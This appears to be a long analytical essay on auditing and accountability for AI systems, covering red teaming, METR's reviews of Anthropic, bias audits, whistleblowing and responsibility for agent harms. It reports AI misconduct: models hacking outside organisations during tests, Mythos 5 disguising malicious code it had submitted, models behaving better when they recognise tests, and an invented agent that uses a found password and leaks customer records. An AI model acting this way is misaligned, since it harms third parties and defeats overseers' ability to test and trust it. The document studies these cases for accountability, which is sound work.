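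Red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, has been the most widely adopted of the audit proposals and is now routine. OpenAI hired more than 50 outside experts to attack GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and that August over 2,000 people tried to break eight companies' models at a hacking conference in Las Vegas. A successful attack proves that a model has a weakness, but a team that finds none may simply have lacked time or skill.

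Bounties, or payments to outsiders who report flaws, have had an uneven history. In 2021 Twitter ran the first large contest to find bias. The winner showed that Twitter's photo-cropping software favoured slim, young and light-skinned faces. In November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter cut the team that had organised the contest. Bounties for getting models to give dangerous answers have done better, perhaps because developers need them. In early 2025 Anthropic paid $55,000 to four entrants who had got past a new set of safeguards.

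Incident sharing began with volunteers. The AI Incident Database opened in late 2020 and drew mostly on press reports, so it was mostly limited to incidents journalists had found. Several laws now require developers to report serious incidents, but the most informative accounts have come from voluntary investigations, such as the one into the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published detailed reports on that break-in (X-Risk Daily, *X-Risk Weekly*, 2026).

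A company's account of an incident needs checking as much as its account of a model. Anthropic wrote to Congress that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later retreated from the letter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed the company could have handled this better.

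### New York's bias audits

New York City was the first American jurisdiction to require audits of hiring software. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies to software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgement about candidates. Before using it, the employer must get an independent bias audit that is no more than a year old, publish a summary of the audit, and tell candidates about the software.

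The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's selection rate. If a tool passes 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The auditor does this for sex, race and combinations of the two, but not for age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.2 can publish the figure and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

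In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked how many employers complied. Their 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than one employer in twenty had published an audit.

The other 373 may not have broken the law. Some of them use no such software. Others may have decided that their software falls outside the narrow definition in the city's rules. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can therefore say that a recruiter considers the score along with everything else, and outsiders cannot tell whether this is true. Wright and colleagues chose their title because a missing report could mean compliance, evasion or neither.

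The city did little to check compliance. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The department had received two complaints in two years, which is not surprising, since rejected candidates who get no notice don't know they have anything to complain about.

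Local Law 144 requires an exact test and an independent auditor, but it still failed, mainly because employers decided for themselves whether they needed an audit. A better law would make every large employer declare which tools it uses, including those it thinks are exempt. The same problem could arise with frontier models if developers can decide for themselves which internal models are capable enough to need outside review.

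### Permission to test, and what queries miss

In 2016 the FAT/ML principles asked companies to let third parties probe their algorithms by giving them technical access and permissive terms of use. The terms mattered because American researchers feared that breaking them, for example by creating fake job applicants to test for discrimination, could be a crime under the federal anti-hacking law. Christian Sandvig and other researchers sued the government over this in June 2016. In March 2020 a federal court in Washington held that breaking a site's terms of use did not by itself violate the law.

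The decision left companies free to sue researchers or close their accounts. This is a bigger obstacle with general-purpose models, because a good test for misuse looks the same as misuse. A researcher who wants to know whether a model will help attack a hospital has to ask it for that help, and the developer's monitoring system may then ban her account.

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two safe harbours, one legal and one technical. The legal one would commit a developer not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosing their findings. The technical one would commit it not to suspend their accounts, and an independent body could decide who qualifies. More than 350 people signed a letter in support. The proposal is a more workable form of the FAT/ML request because it protects only good-faith researchers, and a company cannot give every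 anonymous user permission to ask for an attack.

But Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that rigorous audits of modern models need deeper access than permission to send queries. The table adapts their levels of access to the coding agent.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could learn about the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries | Replies to chosen requests | Whether it takes a dummy password in a trial |
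| Some internals | For example, the probability of each possible next word | How close it came to taking the password when it did not |
| Full internals | Parameters and activations, with the right to train the model further | Whether it has hacking skills that its safeguards conceal |
| The company | Training data, code, logs, test results and staff | Whether it has already done this to the developer |

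Four applications are enough to reconstruct the formula of the bank's loan scorer, but a frontier model accepts any text, so even a million queries cover almost none of what it might do. Safeguards also complicate audits, because someone who could only send requests to Claude Fable 5.1 would be measuring its filters and might wrongly conclude that the model behind them cannot hack.

Deeper access creates risks for the developer, because anyone who can copy the parameters can also leak them, and training records are valuable to competitors. A developer will therefore give such access only to a few people it trusts, which means the auditor is again working under a contract with the developer.

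### METR at Anthropic

The most closely documented relationship of this kind is between Anthropic and METR. It began with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which examined an argument Anthropic had written about its own models. For the review, Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, answered written questions and allowed interviews. A few months later, METR ran a trial assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, as described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

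In one such review, METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claims about the risk from models that automate research, and Anthropic planned changes.

METR's October 2026 review dealt with misalignment, where a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, that harm from known misalignment should be low, and that severe, undetected misalignment in everything a model does is very unlikely. Some of the supporting claims are much weaker and go only as far as "somewhat unlikely". Claude, the model under assessment, also reviewed the assessment, and the report includes that review.

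For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only the internal version of that report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models in July had indeed been low, which they attributed mostly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

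A safety argument that rests mostly on a model's limited capabilities becomes less reassuring with each new release, and Anthropic has released two models since July. The reviewers had only the company's description of its evidence, so they could judge whether the conclusions followed from the facts in the report, but not whether those facts were correct.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that there are six evaluators and that the company cannot veto their conclusions. The first results came three weeks later. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold,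 which outsiders could not have learned from the company's own report.

A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list what it had to leave out. The lightweight October review appeared in full, but readers of the far better informed November study have to take its central evidence on trust. That trade-off is reasonable if they have grounds to trust the auditor.

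Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR, and the two groups are too close. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Staff also move between the organisations. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) announced that he would soon join METR.

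The social ties are a real problem, but rules could reduce it. Under American accounting rules, someone who leaves a company to join its auditor cannot work on the audit of any period when they were at the company, and METR could adopt a similar rule. Few people know how to examine a frontier model, and most of them have friends who build one. The point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it, but METR depends on Anthropic for access. In Bovens's terms, METR can question the company and pass judgement, but someone else decides the consequences.

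Auditors also need a standard to audit against. New York's auditors have a formula, and Raji's would have had a list of principles. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on them. She would rather see the evidence published so that many researchers can argue about it and standards can develop, though the November redactions show how difficult publication will be.

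### When the system recognises the test

Every audit described so far relies on the assumption, rarely stated, that the system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. That assumption holds for the loan formula, COMPAS and the services in Gender Shades.

A famous counterexample emerged in September 2015, when the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had put software into its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests. In a laboratory test, the car's wheels turn on rollers while the steering wheel stays still. The software used signs like this to switch the pollution controls fully on, and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About eleven million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had discovered the discrepancy by driving cars with measuring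 equipment on board.

Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests had been public for ten months when the FAT/ML group drafted its principles. Neither those principles nor ACM's explain what an auditor should do about a system that behaves well only under examination. This oversight was forgivable for scoring formulas, since a bank would have to cheat deliberately to make one behave differently during an audit, as Volkswagen did with its cars.

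A language model can behave differently in tests without anyone cheating. Language models have learned from huge amounts of text, including descriptions of AI tests, and artificial scenarios often look artificial. Researchers have repeatedly found that current models can tell many tests from real use, and that some behave better when they do. METR (2026) warned in March that this could have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than it believes. When AISI replayed the July incident in which a Claude model attacked a real software project, newer Claude models attacked less, but they also wrote more often that they were in a test. Their behavior may really have improved, or they may just be better at recognizing AISI's tests.

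Passing an audit is weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise tests. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about 3/3,000 of the time, or 0.1 per cent. But if the model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, only the other 300 show how it behaves when it thinks the task is real. The limit then rises to 3/300, or 1 per cent. Over 100,000 real tasks, that raises the maximum expected number of failures from about 100 to about 1,000. The tester cannot correct for this without knowing how many tests the model recognised, and a model can recognise a test without writing that it has done so.

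The Volkswagen case also suggests the remedy, which is to measure cars on the road. The equivalent for a model is to examine what it did in real use, through logs that the developer holds and customers may reasonably want kept private. Auditors can also check a model's internal activity, as Anthropic has done, for signs that the model has recognised a test. Both methods need the deepest levels of access in the table, so adversarial auditors, who were the most independent, can do the least about this problem.

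### Whistleblowers and dismissals

When outsiders cannot see the evidence, the public depends more on employees who can. The AI Now Institute recognised this in its 2018 annual report and asked technology companies to protect conscientious objectors, employees who organise, and ethical whistleblowers. Hardly any other text of the period raised the subject.

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's ethical AI team and helped write the internal audit framework, soon lost their jobs at the company. In late 2020, managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper about the dangers of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. She set conditions, including that Google tell her who had objected, and wrote that otherwise she would arrange a date to leave. Google ended her employment in December, before she had named a date. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said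 that the paper ignored relevant research and had arrived too late for proper review. He also said that the company had accepted Gebru's resignation, while Gebru said that Google had fired her. Her description is more natural, since an offer to negotiate a leaving date is not a resignation with immediate effect.

Mitchell then searched her work email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. The company locked her account in January 2021 and dismissed her in February. It said she had moved confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and sex inequality and about Gebru's firing.

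The paper at the centre of the first dispute covered energy use, bias in training data and text that people mistake for a sign of understanding. Companies later discussed all three in their system cards.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 directly concerned outside audit. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the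 three said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, or whether both are partly true, because the evidence is confidential. Almost anything that would help an evaluator find a serious problem is sensitive, so an employee who speaks candidly will eventually come close to breaking a confidentiality rule, and the employer decides how strictly to apply it. Companies that invite evaluators could remove much of this risk to employees by stating in writing what they may tell evaluators and by letting someone outside the company settle disputes.

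The law offers limited help. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, provided they report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act on it. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR as recipients.

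## Human oversight and responsibility when systems act

Audits and whistleblowers can show that a system did harm, but someone still has to be held responsible for it. The FAT/ML principles started from the premise that a human is always ultimately responsible. That was easy to apply to the bank's loan model, because the bank chose the formula and refused the applicant. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps through several companies' software before anyone looks at the result, so it is much less clear which human is responsible.

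### Answerable, at fault, able to intervene

A person can be answerable for a harm, in Bovens's sense, without having done anything wrong. She is at fault if something she wrongly did or failed to do helped cause the harm. She is able to intervene if she could have prevented or stopped it. For example, a minister is answerable for software she has never heard of, and a night-shift operator may be able to switch that software off despite having had no say in how it works.

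*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) also treats liability as a separate concept. A liable person must compensate the victim, and the law sometimes requires this of people who did nothing wrong.

The FAT/ML premise is mainly about who must answer for a system, and an organisation can always make it true by appointing someone. It is harder to defend as a claim about who is at fault. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", because their makers cannot predict what they will do and so cannot fairly be blamed. This argument has some force the first time an agent does something nobody expected, but much less once the behaviour is known. A company that sells an agent knowing that it sometimes ignores instructions has made a choice that others can judge.

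### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers that stop people from answering for harm done by computers. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its maker had reused software from older machines and removed the hardware locks that had hidden the software's faults. Hospital staff saw obscure error messages so often that they learned to continue treatment despite them. The 2022 paper by Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues applies the same four barriers to machine learning.

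The first barrier is the problem of many hands, in which several people contribute to a harm and perhaps none of them made the decisive choice. By 2022 companies were already building products on general-purpose models that others had trained, which added more contributors. An agent adds still more while it runs. If it installs a software package, the package's author becomes a contributor, though neither the author nor the agent's owner knows it.

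The second barrier to accountability is "bugs". Nissenbaum complained that people treated software errors as the "consequence of a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable". Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because nobody expects a model to be right every time. Cooper and colleagues imagine a cancer detector with 94 per cent accuracy, whose developers could dismiss each missed tumour as one of the expected six errors in a hundred. Small error rates matter more with agents. If an agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing something harmful at each step, the chance of at least one harmful action over 200 steps is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent. Someone who measured that rate and accepted it chose to take the risk, and cannot reasonably blame the resulting harm on bad luck.

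People use the computer as a scapegoat, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Air Canada's website chatbot gave a bereaved customer wrong information about fares, and in 2024 the airline told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded the customer C$650.88 in damages. Since January 2026 a Californian law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This is roughly a rule of evidence based on the FAT/ML premise that a human is always responsible for an algorithm's decisions, and it covers AI agents as well as scoring systems.

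An agent can still be a convincing scapegoat for the people responsible for it, because it can generate a confession. After Replit's agent deleted a customer's database in 2025, the press widely quoted its message describing its own catastrophic error of judgement. The useful response came from the company, which announced that it would separate customers' test databases from their live ones.

The last barrier is ownership without liability: software companies claim strong rights over their products but use their contracts to disclaim liability for the damage those products cause. OpenAI's terms for individual users, as published in December 2024, capped the company's liability at $100 or the fees paid over the previous twelve months, whichever was greater. An agent that uses four companies' services operates under four such contracts. Cooper and colleagues noted a newer variant, in which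 a company blames the user for misusing the system, as has happened with Tesla's Autopilot.

### The nearest human

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled, protecting the system's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

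In 2018, an Uber test car with a safety operator on board killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona while driving itself. American investigators found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The operator had been looking at her phone, so she was at fault too. But prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

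Many rules nevertheless rely on a human operator. Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require that human involvement be "meaningful". He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look safe to use.

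Part of Ben Green's evidence came from experiments he ran with Yiling Chen in 2019, in which members of the public predicted whether defendants would reoffend or miss court. People who saw an algorithm's score made worse predictions than the algorithm did alone, and they could not tell when it was wrong. The score also led them to raise their risk estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white ones.

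Professionals can do better than these participants, who were not judges. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. They had other information about each family, so they could notice when a score looked odd.

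An engineer supervising an agent often lacks the means to oversee it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a workshop of thirty experts, lists what an overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and a procedure to follow. The engineer usually has the authority, but she may see only the final output, when the step that mattered happened an hour earlier inside another company's service.

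Asking a supervisor to approve every step an agent takes doesn't help much. If the agent takes 200 steps to fix a fault and each approval takes 30 seconds, she spends 100 minutes on approvals, and could perhaps have fixed the fault herself in that time. If one such run in ten contains a single harmful step, she will also see 1,999 harmless requests for each harmful one, and few people stay alert at that rate. Limiting what the agent can reach works better. Anthropic reported in 2025 that confining its coding agent to approved files and network addresses had cut permission requests by 84 per cent in internal use.

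Green would require an organisation to show that its form of oversight works before relying on it. A software company could do this quite cheaply by planting harmful steps in some of an agent's runs and counting how many the company's engineers catch.

### A leak in two hundred steps

Suppose the coding agent is again trying to find out why the payments service crashes. At step 90 it opens a configuration file that contains the stray password. At step 140 a test fails for lack of realistic data. The agent uses the password to enter the customer database, copies 5,000 real records into a test file and, at step 163, uploads the file to an online debugging service. The software company pays another firm for this service, which makes uploads readable to anyone with the link. The tests pass, and the agent writes a summary that mentions "sample data". The run takes 25 minutes. A week later a stranger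 finds the records.

| Party | What it knew | What it could have stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer of the model | That the model sometimes uses passwords it finds, but nothing about this company's files | The habit, by further training, or the surprise, by warning customers |
| Software company (deployer) | That the agent could open every file in the project, and that staff sometimes left passwords there | Nearly everything, by removing the password or keeping the agent away from live data |
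| Debugging service (tool provider) | That a paying customer had uploaded a file | The exposure, by making uploads private unless the customer chose otherwise |
| Engineer (user) | Her own request and the agent's summary | The run, if she had watched it step by step |

The software company must answer to its customers whatever the explanation, because it held their data. It is also most at fault, because leaving a live password in a project was careless long before agents existed. The developer's fault depends on whether it disclosed the habit. If its system card described the habit, the software company ignored a warning. If the developer knew and kept quiet, it left its customers to find out by accident. The debugging service chose a risky default, but it could not have known that the file held real people's details without reading its customers' files. The engineer did almost nothing wrong,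 but her name is on the request, and she is the obvious person to discipline in a hurried inquiry.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want to turn this kind of judgement into a calculation. They measure each party's causal contribution as a difference between two probabilities:

contribution = P(harm in the run as it happened) − P(harm in the same run without that party's part)

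Only parties who could reasonably have foreseen the harm bear responsibility in proportion to their contribution to it. The remaining responsibility falls to institutions, such as standards bodies, that could have closed the gap but did not.

The leak happened, so the first probability is 1. Suppose the probability would have been 0 without the password, 0.1 with a model that almost always asks before using a password, 0.2 with private uploads, and 0.7 with a more careful request from the engineer. Subtracting each from 1 gives contributions of 1 for the software company, 0.9 for the developer, 0.8 for the debugging service and 0.3 for the engineer. These add up to 3 rather than 1 because several different changes would each probably have prevented the leak. Dividing each contribution by the total gives shares of 33, 30, 27 and 10 per cent. If the engineer could not have foreseen the leak,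 her share falls to zero, but the formula does not determine whether her 10 per cent goes to the other parties or to institutions.

Measuring people's contributions by what would have changed without their actions can also clear them of all responsibility. If two suppliers had each left a working password in the project, removing either password would have changed nothing, so both suppliers would have a contribution of zero. Lawyers have long argued about such cases, and more logging will not resolve them.

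Hu and colleagues have stronger evidence for detecting failures than for assigning blame. Their monitors read an agent's actions as it works and predict which runs will fail, and on four sets of test tasks the monitors did much better than chance. In one web-browsing example, Hu and colleagues trace an unsuitable search query to a skill developer who had not set limits on searching, but a warning that a run will probably fail does not show whose omission caused the failure.

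### Identifiers, logs and the AI Agent Index

Researchers on accountability started to deal with agents in 2023, when Alan Chan and colleagues published "Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" at FAccT, the conference that grew out of the FAT/ML workshops. They identified four properties that make a system more agentic:

- Underspecification: people give it a goal without saying how to reach it.
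- Directness of impact: it acts without a human in between.
- Goal-directedness: it behaves as if it were designed to achieve some particular objective.
- Long-term planning: its decisions depend on one another over a long period.

"Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" (Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four characteristics that make a system more agentic: underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning. The coding agent has all four, while the loan scorer has hardly any of them. The paper also says that calling a system agentic does not shift responsibility away from people. It did more than any of the 2016 to 2020 proposals to connect the earlier concern about human accountability with agentic systems, though by then many people could see such systems coming.

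In 2024 Chan and another group proposed three measures for making agents visible. An agent identifier shows the services and people an agent deals with that it is an agent, and can include who runs it. Real-time monitoring flags dangerous behaviour in time to stop it. An activity log records what the agent did. With an identifier, the debugging service could have treated the upload with more suspicion, and the stranger who found the records would have had someone to call. But anyone who runs an agent on their own computer can leave the identifier off. Services would then have to turn away unidentified visitors, which would be hard on people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

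Products on the market fell well short of this. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Leon Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, examined public information on 30 prominent agents. Developers had disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of them, and there was no information about third-party testing for 23. Of the 13 most autonomous agents, only four had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself. Almost all the agents depended on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the company selling an agent often had not trained the model inside it. Most agents also had no documented practice of identifying themselves as AI to outsiders. The index covers only what companies publish, and some of them surely test more than they disclose, but customers choosing an agent can rely only on the published information.

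### Records good enough for a review

Reviewability is the proposal from the earlier debate that best fits agents. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, took it from English administrative law, in which courts examine how officials reached a decision as well as the decision itself. They proposed that organisations keep records of the whole process, technical and human, from the first idea for a system to its effects, so that someone else can reconstruct what happened. They thought explanations of models missed too much, because problems often come from what people used the model for or assumed about it. They also described "unwitting opacity", in which people fail to record information without meaning to hide it.

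Their definition covers only decisions about people and organisations, so, like the definitions in the laws of the time, it does not cover the coding agent. The instrument, however, works very well. A log of 200 commands would show that the agent used the password, but not the facts on which fault depends: who had left the password there, who had connected the debugging service, and who had decided that the agent could run unattended.

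Records need more entries when agents hand work to other agents. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose a "decision–action lineage", a chain of records from source data to final effect with one entry for each handoff. But each entry may be held by a different company. In 2023 Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh used the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what one company can see along its supply chain. The software company can read its own logs but not the developer's, and it may not know which other firms the debugging service uses.

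Complete records also threaten privacy, because a full log of the leak would repeat the 5,000 customer records. Jenkins and colleagues suggest remedies such as logs with layers that different people may open, and rules that keep evidence of incidents longer than routine data.

Someone also has to search the records. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during hacking tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan missed a set of transcripts, which the company noticed in August while assembling material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. The evidence had been in Anthropic's files for seven months, and the company found it only because an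 outsider was about to look at them. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

### The July 2026 test at AISI

The incident at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a harder case than the invented leak because several careful organisations took part. AISI ran one hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of those runs, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. When someone publicly challenged malicious code that Mythos 5 had submitted to a real software project, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

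Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected. This does not establish a general rate, because AISI had set up unusual conditions and the runs were not independent. One agent had left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

AISI could have intervened at several points. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the task led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. AISI had no real-time monitoring for the exercise, so its general security systems raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. The software project's last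 safeguard was its maintainer, who had no part in the test and had not agreed to one.

AISI responded first, and fairly well. It published its report a week after the discovery, notified GitHub and other affected parties, helped clean up, and planned an independent review by METR. It also admitted that it had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

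Anthropic's first response focused more on the testing. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes Anthropic's call for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents". In October the company published an analysis of the model and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Because Anthropic trained the model, the phrase is better read as an admission that its product has a serious defect, though a reader of Nissenbaum might suspect scapegoating, since calling the conduct dishonest blames the model.

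The later investigation supports dividing the fault between the two organisations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that, in simulated repetitions, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were part of the simulation. AISI had already reported that some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. The set-up therefore made the attacks possible but does not fully explain them. Models from other companies gave similar results, so a buyer could not avoid the problem just by changing supplier.

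Neither organisation can establish what Mythos 5 took to be real during the original run. This matters less for assigning responsibility than it would with a human attacker, whose beliefs a court considers in order to decide guilt and punishment, because nobody is proposing to punish the model. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as evidence of a failure even when the model has written that everything is simulated.

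AISI's position as a forum was also awkward. It exists to examine developers' models on the public's behalf, but in this case it had to examine itself, with help from the developer whose model it was testing. Publishing the details quickly was the best remedy available at the time, though the planned METR review would be a better one.

### Liability along the supply chain

Contracts often settle in advance who pays for a harm. In September 2026, the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers, which are often less powerful and worse placed to identify risks. The committee wants whoever is best able to prevent a harm to be responsible for it, and called for an AI bill and a new regulator.

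The principle is sound, but it doesn't always identify a single party. In the invented leak, the software company was best placed to remove the password, and the developer to change the model's behavior. If the developer had to pay for all the damage, its customers would have less reason to manage their passwords carefully. The incidents in testing raise the same issue. TechSpot reported that outside evaluators must now verify the limits of their networks, state clearly what is out of bounds and monitor agents continuously. This shifts work from the developer to the evaluators, as the committee fears, but evaluators build the networks and are the right party to check them.

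Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for many harms that have multiple contributors. The party best placed to prevent the harm pays without anyone having to prove fault, so victims no longer go uncompensated because the causes are hard to trace. The drawback is that a careful company pays as much for a given accident as a careless one, although it should have fewer accidents.

A revised EU directive on product liability treats software, including AI, as a product whose maker can be liable without fault. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply it. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal files. It would not help most of the 5,000 customers, whose records became public but were not destroyed. In 2022 the European Commission also proposed a directive on liability for AI, to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

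Those customers would do better under the GDPR, which entitles people to compensation for distress as well as financial loss. If several companies are responsible for the same unlawful processing, a victim can claim the whole amount from any one of them, and the companies then divide the bill among themselves. The victim therefore doesn't have to trace 200 steps through other firms' software. But the GDPR covers only personal data. If the agent had instead used the password to shut down the payments service, shopkeepers who lost a day's sales would have to rely on contracts, most of which they had not signed, or prove negligence by a company whose logs they had never seen.
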